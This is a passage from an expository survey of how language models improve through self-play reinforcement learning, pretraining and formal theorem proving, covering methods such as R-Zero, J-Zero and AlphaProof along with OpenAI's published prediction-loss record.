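Zhao and colleagues trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and compared them with models that others had trained by RL on problems collected by people. Of these comparison models, Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained on mathematics, and AceCoder and CodeR1 on code. The table shows some of the results.

| Training | Starting model | Human-set problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
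|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | General | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | General | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Coding | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| AceCoder | Coding | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| CodeR1 | Instruction-tuned | 12,000 | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

The coding version of Absolute Zero had the best average, 1.8 points above the next model, even though it used no human-set problems. But the models in this comparison were trained from different starting models. When both methods started from the same general model, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 1.8 points higher than Absolute Zero. With Llama-3.1-8B as the starting model, training on human-set problems also gave a slightly better result, raising the average from 16.0 to 20.5, compared with 19.2 for Absolute Zero.

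The most surprising result is that the coding model's mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although it practised only on code. AceCoder's average rose by less than five points from the same starting point, so the kind of puzzle seems to matter. However, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the general model already scored 37.0 in mathematics. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from drawing out ability the base model already had, especially since random rewards can also raise Qwen models' mathematics scores.

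Absolute Zero replaces the human-set problems used in RL, but it still relies on human text. "Zero data" means that nobody added problems or answers after pretraining. The model had already learned Python, mathematics and the form of programming exercises from trillions of tokens of text and code, much of it written by people. Models that started with more ability also gained more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points.

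### When no interpreter can supply the answer

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, extend the idea to mathematics questions in ordinary language. They make two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer then counts as correct. If a share p̂ of its answers match, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 · |p̂ − ½|

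minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. Before the penalty, the reward is 1 if five of the ten answers match and 0.4 if eight do. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven answers match. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026), which instead relies on a program to check answers, points out that the Solver has to attempt every candidate question for this filter to work. That means 80,000 answers per round before the Solver's training begins.

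Three rounds of training raised the mathematics average of a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters by about seven points, from 42.6. Training on questions from an untrained Challenger gave roughly a third of that gain. The model's own questions were nearly as useful as human-labelled ones. Averaged over the seven mathematics tests, the model scored 49.9 after training on its own questions, 50.6 after training on the human-labelled questions, and 51.0 after training on a mixture of the two.

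The weakness of this method is that the most common answer can be wrong. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 14, but five of the ten attempts give 12 and three give 14. The question passes the filter, and the update then makes the Solver more likely to answer 12 and less likely to answer 14. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to supply the true answers and estimated that the most common answer was correct for 79% of questions in the first round but 63% in the third. The vote became less reliable because the questions were getting harder.

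SPICE, another 2025 method, draws its problems from documents. According to *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), the documents give the problem-setter information that the solver lacks and make invented facts less common. Documents can also contain facts that the model has never learned. However, the method depends on human text again, this time during RL. Liu and colleagues add that a fixed collection of documents limits how well the problems can keep up with an improving solver.

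### Tasks that have no single right answer

A vote is little help in judging a poem or a piece of advice, because good answers can differ completely. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, try to avoid judging answers at all. A Proposer writes a request q and a hint h, and a Generator answers the request without the hint. The Proposer's reward is based on how much less likely that answer becomes once the Generator sees the hint:

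δ = (1/T) · Σₜ [ log π(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) − log π(aₜ | q, h, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

Here a₁ to a_T are the tokens of the answer and π is the Generator. If the hint lowers the probability of every token from 0.50 to 0.40, δ is about 0.22. A large δ suggests that the hint contained something the Generator had not used in its answer. The Generator then answers again with the hint, and training raises the probability of this answer relative to the one it gave without the hint. This training uses only the half of the pairs with lower δ, partly because a hint with a very high δ may give the answer away.

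After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for a Qwen model and from 42.8 to 43.9 for a Llama model. Qwen's accuracy on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest rose from 7.2% to 12.4%, although most of the practice requests were for tasks such as advice and writing. But the method has an obvious gap, because a misleading hint can change an answer as much as a helpful one, and nothing outside the two models checks which kind a hint was. The paper's mathematical guarantee assumes that most of the hinted answers are better.

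In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) add a third network, a Judge that scores answers, and train it alongside the Challenger and Solver. They reason that a fixed judge stops being useful once it can't detect the differences between the Solver's answers. To train the Judge without human labels, they construct pairs of answers in which one should be better. In some pairs, the Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering. In others, an answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one written in a single attempt.

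They checked these assumptions with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. It preferred the Solver's answer in 87.9% of pairs at first and in about 66% later. It preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of pairs in the first round, so most of those labels were wrong. Later in training, it preferred the assembled answer in roughly 70% to 80% of pairs. The table shows average results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

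| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero kept improving through ten rounds, whereas R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. A version with a fixed Judge kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off, which supports training the Judge. But the fixed Judge still provided about 80% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. This fixed Judge was an existing reward model that other researchers had trained to score answers, so J-Zero used more outside knowledge than its name suggests. Language models also judged the open-ended tests, which leaves some doubt about how much a human reader would notice the improvement.

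### Whether self-set problems take a model beyond its start

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, tested Absolute Zero models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems than the starting models when k was small but fewer when k was large, much as Yue and colleagues had found for RL on human-set problems. The difference at large k was not statistically significant, so self-play may have made the models more reliable without reducing the range of problems they could solve. It didn't noticeably widen that range.

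Chae and colleagues also argue formally that self-play can't find solutions to which the base model gives zero probability. This rules out few solutions, because a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. In practice, the limit is that some solutions are too rare to turn up during training. A good series of problems could in principle make these solutions more common one step at a time, as partial credit did for Sun and colleagues' model.

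Absolute Zero produces a series of increasingly hard problems. When Chae and colleagues took 800 deduction puzzles from different stages of training, the later ones were harder to solve. But the puzzles all take the same three forms, and a puzzle can be harder without requiring new ideas. Changing the proposer's reward to favour puzzles with a 50% success rate, as R-Zero does, lowered final accuracy by 2%, so controlling difficulty better doesn't seem to be enough on its own.

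### Why the gains stop

Self-play usually helps most in the first few rounds. In R-Zero, a model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, and one with 4 billion peaked after three and then declined sharply. Wrong answers may contribute to the decline but can't fully explain it. In a separate check, the smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its self-generated answers were correct, while the largest was still improving when only 48.8% were.

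Loss of variety is another likely cause. Chae and colleagues measured the entropy of the models' output, which is low when a model nearly always writes the same thing. Entropy fell during self-play, as it does in ordinary RL, but more slowly when they stopped training the proposer. The problems can also become repetitive. Removing R-Zero's penalty for similar questions lowered its mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8. However, the penalty compares the wording of questions within a batch, so a Challenger could avoid it by rewording the same idea.

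Huang and colleagues suspect that R-Zero's decline is partly a form of model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train repeatedly on model-written data. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues trained each new language model on text written by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and the text eventually became repetitive and nonsensical.

Rare methods are much more likely than common ones to disappear when a model is trained on its own solutions. Suppose 1% of a model's solutions use a certain method, and the next round of training uses 100 of its solutions. The chance that none of them uses the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, the next model has no examples of the method to learn from, and later rounds are unlikely to bring it back.

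Keeping the original data largely prevents the problem. Shumailov and colleagues found that the deterioration was much milder when a tenth of the original data remained in each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, also in 2024, found that models stayed stable when synthetic data was added to the old data instead of replacing it. Dohmatob and colleagues had already shown that, in a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that adding to the data in the same model keeps the error below about 1.64 times its first value, however many rounds follow.

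Drift matters for the experience route because the easiest way to prevent it in a self-training loop is to keep some human data. In R-Zero, training on a mixture of self-made and human-labelled problems worked slightly better than training on either alone. A loop can also reuse its own earlier material, as Absolute Zero does with the valid puzzles it stores.

Liu and colleagues' position paper offers a broader explanation. It argues that a loop stalls when it produces more data without giving the model more to learn. The paper quantifies how much there is to learn using epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues' measure of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

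Their small experiments used Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. Induction puzzles contained much more learnable structure than the other two kinds, and stronger proposers produced puzzles with more of it. But over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount went up and down sharply instead of rising steadily. They propose three changes:

- Pass the solver's improvements on to the proposer and the checker, so that all of them keep up with one another.
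- Give the model more parameters or more time to think as the problems become richer.
- Have the system look for outside information that addresses its current weaknesses.

J-Zero's results support the first proposal, at least for the checker. The other two are plausible but largely untested in such loops. Bigger models peaked later in R-Zero, which fits the second proposal, but they still declined. Liu and colleagues caution that their measure is new, and that data can be rich in structure without being useful for any task people care about. The third proposal would make the loop less self-contained, because it would depend less on what the model already knows.

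### What an outside check changes

Model collapse experiments usually train each model on the previous model's unfiltered output. Rejecting wrong answers can make the training data more accurate than the model's average output. For example, if a model solves a kind of problem 30% of the time, most of its solutions are wrong, but checking them leaves only the correct ones to train on. The interpreter in Absolute Zero stays equally reliable as the programs get harder, whereas a vote among the model's answers becomes less reliable.

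The difference may explain why one model can play both roles in Absolute Zero. When Huang and colleagues used a single model for both roles in R-Zero, performance peaked after one round, and by the third only 32.6% of the self-made answers were correct, compared with 48.8% for separate models. They suspect that a model is overconfident when it answers its own questions.

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, by Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), takes the language model out of the data-making process, so the model's own mistakes can't enter its training data. Separate networks learn board games through self-play and look-ahead search, much as AlphaGo Zero did. A program replays the moves they considered, discards any record that the rules of the game don't reproduce, and turns the rest into written explanations. After training on these, a Qwen model won 45%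 of games of kinds it had not trained on, up from 15%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. But the model had already learned mathematics in pretraining, so the gain in mathematics may again come partly from drawing out what it knew.

Running a program in an interpreter can confirm that it outputs 20, but this outside check can't restore a method that the model has stopped trying or show whether a puzzle is worth solving. It also can't settle questions about the physical world, such as whether a drug works.

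All of these experiments began self-play with pretrained language models. A network with random weights would almost never write a working program, so in Absolute Zero it would have almost no puzzles to solve. Cowsik and colleagues do start their pair of networks from random weights, but their learner gets a prediction target at every byte, whereas Absolute Zero's solver gets a single reward for a complete answer. To start from random weights, a loop like Absolute Zero would need puzzles that an untrained network can write and sometimes solve by luck, such as very short programs that output a single 0 or 1.

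## What the largest language models show about pretraining and reinforcement learning

Most of the models in the experiments so far were small. The largest commercial systems are far more capable, and OpenAI has now published enough about its own to show how prediction and ability changed over several years. This evidence is observational, because a developer may change the network size, the data, the amount of RL, how long the model reasons before answering, and which tools it can use between releases, and outsiders rarely learn by how much. All of these systems also started from human text, so their history can suggest what more pretraining or more RL adds, but not what a system would be like without text.

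### OpenAI's record of prediction loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its base models since GPT-3.5 on internal code that it had kept out of training. The table adds the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model gave to the true next token, which is e raised to the power of minus the log-perplexity.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the true token | Models | What OpenAI associates with this level |
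|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.8 | above 45% | Recent models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | A recent model | Results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Future models | Further major abilities, of an unknown kind |

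The differences in loss look small because they are averages per token. Over a program of 1,000 tokens, a loss of 0.76 instead of 0.91 makes the whole program about 10⁶⁵ times as likely. If correct solutions to hard problems gained even a small part of that increase, RL would have many more of them to reinforce.

OpenAI admits several weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different test data and training mixtures, so their scores aren't comparable, and predicting code is not a useful task in itself. The measure also doesn't capture gains made after pretraining, and because the lowest possible score is unknown, nobody can tell exactly how impressive the recent progress is. If that score were 0.6, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have removed almost half of the avoidable loss, but if it were 0.2, only about a fifth. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports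 similar doubts from Google DeepMind researchers, who said that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, and from Microsoft's AI chief, who said that different developers' scores aren't directly comparable.

### The sudden fall in 2026

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal one (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

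The earlier line makes progress look steadier than it was. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, a drop that would take more than three and a half years at the line's rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from a dip for the unusually large GPT-4.5. It started falling again with GPT-5.3.

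Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. He also passes on a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change it made with GPT-4o to its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code equally well would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. Left uncorrected, such a rise could have hidden real progress after GPT-4.

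The choice of test data could exaggerate the recent fall as well. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions that developers still adjust the share of code in the training mixture. A model trained on more code will usually predict code better, even if it hasn't improved much on other text. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training computation. Without that plot, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs.

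OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to AI systems helping with the work. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't require an underlying change in the pace of progress. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then in about March 2026 a model code-named Spud brought two years of research together at once. The company could then catch up quickly using computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but it fits OpenAI's own account.

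If gw is right, OpenAI may have had trouble training larger models on human text during the flat years, so those years don't show that the text had stopped being useful. The catch-up would also end once the company had used up its spare computing power, so extending the steep line far into the future would be a mistake.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

The flat stretch is the closest thing in this record to a natural experiment, because prediction stayed roughly constant while other things changed. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 153.8 for GPT-5.2. METR's "time horizon" is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a time horizon of four minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Anthropic's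 Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's time horizon was therefore about six hours, some 90 times GPT-4's.

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity on internal code | about 0.91 | little changed |
| Epoch's Capabilities Index | 125.8 | 153.8 |
| METR's time horizon | 4 minutes | about 6 hours |

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. If better prediction were the only source of new ability, the index should hardly have moved. Pachocki could still reply that GPT-4's base model already had these abilities and that RL took almost three years to draw them out. But that would make his thesis hard to test, because it would be compatible with almost any gain in ability at a constant loss.

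The comparison doesn't show that RL alone was responsible. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time reasoning models appeared, but notes that developers began to use more RL, more computation for each answer and written-out reasoning over the same few months. These changes also depend on each other, because a model that has learned through RL to reason at length needs the extra computation to benefit from it.

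Pretraining may also have helped by making models cheaper to run, which the loss doesn't measure. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 at launch and $1.75 for GPT-5.2. Prices also reflect hardware and competition, but a drop that large suggests that the newer model was much cheaper to run at a similar loss. RL requires a model to write millions of long attempts, so lowering the cost of each attempt allows much more practice on the same budget.

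GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, helps to separate the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). It was much larger than GPT-4o and had better pretraining, but it did not reason at length before answering. In OpenAI's own launch results, it solved 36.7% of the problems on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o and 87.3% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. Better pretraining clearly helped, but RL and long reasoning helped far more in contest mathematics. Rewards are easiest to check in mathematics, so their relative benefits could be quite different in history or medicine.

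The gains from RL appear to be uneven. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, one of Epoch AI's measures, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent RL training has not focused on this kind of setup. If so, much of what RL added was skill at the kinds of task the models had practised.

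Benchmarks may also overstate the general gain, because most of them use tasks with a clear right answer, as most RL training does. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the tasks models can handle in real research work are much shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply, and that the gap is growing. The models improved a lot between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but the table's figures probably exaggerate how much of that improvement carries over to messier work.

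Tools also make the cause of recent gains harder to identify. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus credits much of the progress to code interpreters, automatic checks and "harnesses", the software that surrounds a model and manages its work. He sees this as support for combining neural networks with conventional symbolic software. The benchmark scores don't show how much each part contributed.

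### When both began to move

From early 2026, prediction and ability improved together. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 167 on Epoch's index, about 13 points higher than GPT-5.2 nearly nine months earlier. That is a gain of roughly 18 points a year, compared with an average of about ten a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Ability gains sped up much less than the fall in loss did. The index has no natural unit, so the two rates can't be compared directly, and a one-point gain near the top may represent more progress than one near the bottom. Still, the pattern fits the view that RL drove most of the progress for several years and pretraining then began to contribute again. It fits less well with the view that ability simply follows the loss.

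METR also investigated Anthropic. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and thought AI systems' own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The acceleration is clearest when unreleased models are included. But Anthropic has not published its models' prediction losses, so its record can't show whether better pretraining was responsible.

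A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful product. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways, and he still mostly uses a competing model. This is one user's judgement, but it is a reminder that training after pretraining can make a model worse in some respects.

### How much computation goes into RL

Developers used to devote very little computation to RL compared with pretraining. DeepSeek's published figures imply that turning its base model into R1 took about 5% as much computing time as pretraining had. For DeepSeek-V3.2, in late 2025, the company reported that all training after pretraining cost more than 10% as much as pretraining. A comment in *tdko's Shortform* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used similar amounts of computation for RL and pretraining on its Grok model. OpenAI, Anthropic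 and Google have not published comparable figures, so outsiders don't know RL's current share of training computation in their largest models.

Part of this growth in RL can happen only once. A developer that raises RL from 5% to 50% of a fixed training budget gets ten times as much of it, but can't get another tenfold increase unless the whole budget grows. The rapid gains after 2024 may therefore be partly due to an early phase, now over, when developers could greatly expand RL without increasing their total budgets.

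How far the gains continue is a separate matter. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), describes experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. The researchers found that a model's success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as RL computation C increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the computation needed to get halfway from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, C_mid is 1,000 hours and B is 1. It reaches 40% after 1,000 hours, 56% after 10,000 and 59.6% after 100,000, so the last 90,000 hours add less than four points.

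Many common design choices changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling but hardly changed the ceiling. Other choices did change it, as did the base model. A larger model overtook the smaller one's final result using about a sixth of the RL computation. This supports the view that pretraining limits what RL can achieve, but the ceiling in the formula applies to one model, one method and one set of problems. The researchers mostly tested on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so the curve is weak evidence of how RL affects performance on unfamiliar tasks. A system that keeps generating different problems might not have a fixed ceiling, though self-play experiments on language models have tended to stall as well.

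Models may still depend on people even when RL takes a larger share of the computation. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, describes RL as a way of making data, in which developers use computation to find attempts that pass a check and then train the model on them. He argues that for each skill, the model first needs examples from hundreds of human experts, who also write the rules for marking its attempts. Companies that supply this material earn billions of dollars a year. He attributes much of the progress to buying human expertise one skill at a time, even when most of the computation went into the model's own attempts.

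### The supply of human text

Learning from experience becomes more attractive if human-written text runs out. In 2024, Epoch estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repeated use, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that developers will use up this stock between 2026 and 2032. Patel estimates that today's leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, so the largest training sets could already be close to the limit.

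Yet OpenAI's pretraining loss fell fastest in 2026, when the shortage of public text was supposed to begin. The company may have used larger networks, more private data or better methods, all of which can improve prediction without new public text. The drop shows that pretraining had not reached its limit by late 2026, but not how much longer human text can sustain progress.

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. Language models wrote 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's public training dataset, or about 30%, mostly by rewriting web pages. Alibaba says that earlier Qwen models wrote trillions of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training data. That is far more than the 400 billion synthetic tokens in Phi-4's. The developers of the largest closed models don't publish what share of their training data is synthetic.

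Rewritten text seems to work best as a supplement to original text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) found that training only on rewritten web text was no faster than training on the originals. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds original text reached the same loss five to ten times as fast. Rewriting a page can make its contents easier to learn, but it doesn't add facts about the world that neither the page nor the rewriting model contained.

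Model-written text also makes it harder to tell where an ability came from. Suppose a model learns through RL to solve a new kind of problem, and the developer adds its checked solutions to the next model's pretraining data. The next base model will predict such solutions better and may produce them before any RL. In a record like OpenAI's, this would look like progress in pretraining, although the solutions came from trial and error. Abilities attributed to RL also depend on pretraining, since the first model could only find those solutions with the help of what it had learned from text.

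### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is one of the better tests of how these systems cope with new situations. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests of general reasoning, released it in March 2026. It consists of small games on a coloured grid that come without instructions. The player has to try actions, work out what they do and what the goal is, and then reach it. Later levels add new rules. People can solve all of the games. The foundation keeps some of them private, so a model can't have read about their solutions.

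The score depends on efficiency as well as success. For each level, it is roughly the square of the ratio between the number of actions a person needed and the number the model took, so a model that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. A very low score can therefore result from slow exploration or from total failure.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
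| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

These are the best results at each date, and the foundation treats the standard setup as the fair basis for comparison. An average of 62.7% could mean that Astra finished every level with about a quarter more actions than a person, or that it played some levels efficiently and failed at others. Either would be a large improvement in six months. The extra 37 points in the last row came from software that manages what stays in the model's context during a game. Astra's weights were the same, so its ability to learn a new game depended heavily on how well it kept track of its recent experience.

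Supporters of the text route can point to Astra, a system built on human text that learned to play games nobody had explained to it. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's statement that researchers see no transfer anywhere. It also weakens the claim that starting with text prevents a system from learning by experiment, since Astra learns that way within a game.

Supporters of learning from experience can reply that text alone wasn't enough, since models trained on a large part of the web scored almost nothing in March. They can also cite a preview of the test in the summer of 2025, when a small network that learned by trying actions won the competition with 12.58%, well ahead of the leading language models. It used no language and learned mainly which actions changed the screen. The preview had different games and rules, so its score isn't comparable with those in the table. But the result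 shows that a system with very little prior knowledge can make some progress on a task like this through direct experience.

Neither side can be sure what caused the rise between March and September. OpenAI's prediction loss was falling quickly in those months, and its models were also getting more RL. Once the foundation had published example games, developers could have built thousands of similar ones for practice. That practice would cover the format and the habit of exploring, though the details of the private games would still be new. A stronger test of generalisation would use a new format that developers had no chance to prepare for. The foundation says it doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of general AI.

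### Why the credit cannot be divided

The gains from pretraining and RL also depend on each other, so even with perfect records we could not assign each a fixed share of the credit. Suppose a model solves a problem only if it knows a suitable method and applies it correctly. At first it knows a suitable method for 20% of problems and applies it correctly 30% of the time, so it solves 6%. With better pretraining it knows a method for 80% of problems, and with RL it applies the method correctly 90% of the time, so it solves 72%.

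| Order of improvement | Gain from RL | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| RL first | 12 points | 54 points |
| Pretraining first | 48 points | 18 points |

Both rows have the same two improvements in a different order. OpenAI followed one of these orders, making most of its shift to RL before the steep fall in loss, so the size of each jump doesn't measure how important its cause was.

A developer could learn more by applying the same RL, with equal computation, to several of its base models, from GPT-3.5's to the latest. The results would show how much improvements in pretraining help when the amount of RL is fixed. They wouldn't show whether human text is necessary, because even the weakest of these models was trained on an enormous amount of it. Testing that would require training a system of similar size without text and giving it problems that can be judged by the same standard.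 Mathematics would suit this comparison because a computer can check a proof whatever its source.

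## Mathematics, where both routes have been tried

People have written down centuries of mathematics, which a language model can learn to predict. A computer can also check a proof completely, so a system can practise without a person marking its work. The usual tool for this is Lean, a programming language in which a proof is a series of commands called tactics. Each tactic changes what remains to be proved, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. Mathlib is a large shared library of mathematics that people have written in Lean.

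### Theorems made by a machine

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind presented in January 2024, learned to solve Olympiad geometry problems without seeing any human proofs. Its developers made the training data roughly like this:

1. A program draws a random figure, such as a triangle with some extra points and lines.
2. A deduction engine applies the rules of geometry until nothing new follows.
3. For each fact it finds, the program works backwards to the fewest starting conditions that the fact needs.
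4. If the proof uses a point that the theorem itself doesn't mention, the program marks it as a construction that a solver would have to think of adding.

This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, about nine million of which needed an added construction. A small language model started from random weights and learned to predict the next token of these proofs. On a new problem, the engine deduces what it can. If that doesn't solve the problem, the model suggests a new point and the engine tries again.

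AlphaGeometry's engine solved 14 of 30 Olympiad problems by itself and 18 with human-written rules for adding points. With the language model it solved 25, about as many as an average gold medallist. The model had therefore learned something from the machine-made theorems that the human-written rules lacked. But the method needs an engine that can work out nearly everything that follows from a random starting point, and nobody has one for most of mathematics. AlphaGeometry also learned by prediction rather than trial and error, so it is evidence that training data need not come from humans, but not evidence for RL.

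### How AlphaProof learns

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, describe AlphaProof, which works on algebra, number theory and other subjects that can be written in Lean. Its network has about 3 billion parameters and learned in stages:

1. It pretrained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from the human proofs in Mathlib. Each example paired an unfinished proof with the tactic that a person used next.
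3. It practised by RL on a huge collection of Lean statements.
4. For the hardest test problems, it practised again on variants of the one problem it was trying to solve.

The statements for the third stage came indirectly from people. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary prose into some 80 million Lean statements. Hubert and colleagues report that the translator succeeded on its first attempt 60% of the time. Its errors did less harm than one might expect, because a mistranslated problem is usually still a mathematical statement. AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them, so even a false one can be useful practice.

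The search resembles AlphaZero's. The network suggests promising tactics and estimates how many more the proof will need, and each tactic costs one point of reward. But in Lean a tactic can split a goal into several, all of which need proofs. For example, one way to show that n² + n is always even is to treat even and odd n separately. The search values a split by its harder part:

V = −1 + min(V₁, V₂)

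If the even case needs three more tactics and the odd case seven, V is −1 − 7, or −8. Averaging the two cases would make a split look promising even when one case was hopeless. The network trains on each proof that Lean accepts, which improves the next search.

The last stage is the closest to what supporters of self-generated problems propose. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of a hard problem, such as special cases, easier versions and generalisations. AlphaProof trains on these with the same RL loop and keeps returning to the original. The variants provide the gradual rise in difficulty that board games provide automatically, but a model trained on human text has to write them.

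Hubert and colleagues measured the gains from longer search and from practice on variants. The table gives rounded results for past Olympiad problems and for the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Computing time is for one of Google's AI chips.

| Method | Computing time per problem | Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 minutes | 33% | 28% |
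| Longer search | 12 hours | 44% | 39% |
| Practice on variants | 50 days | 54% | 46% |
| Longer practice on variants | 500 days | 58% | 56% |

Practice on variants clearly helped, but it used at least 100 times as much computation as the longer search, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning. It also doesn't show how much AlphaProof benefited from starting with human data. Measuring that would require a version that began with random weights, and DeepMind has not published one.

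At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems, which Google DeepMind (2024) describes as the first silver-medal result by an AI system. AlphaProof solved three, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42, one point below gold. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the work took several days of computation. Contestants get nine hours. AlphaProof solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

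### Gold medals in ordinary prose

A year later, general language models did better without Lean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold, by writing proofs in English within the contest's time limits. The Olympiad's graders marked DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's. Lean-based systems had also improved. Lean's timeline lists a gold for Harmonic's Aristotle and a silver for ByteDance's Seed Prover.

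These results are a success for training on text followed by RL. They also weaken Silver and Sutton's suggestion that human language is a poor medium for thought, at least at this level. But the winning models were a year newer than AlphaProof and probably much larger, so the comparison doesn't show that learning through prose works better than learning through formal proof.

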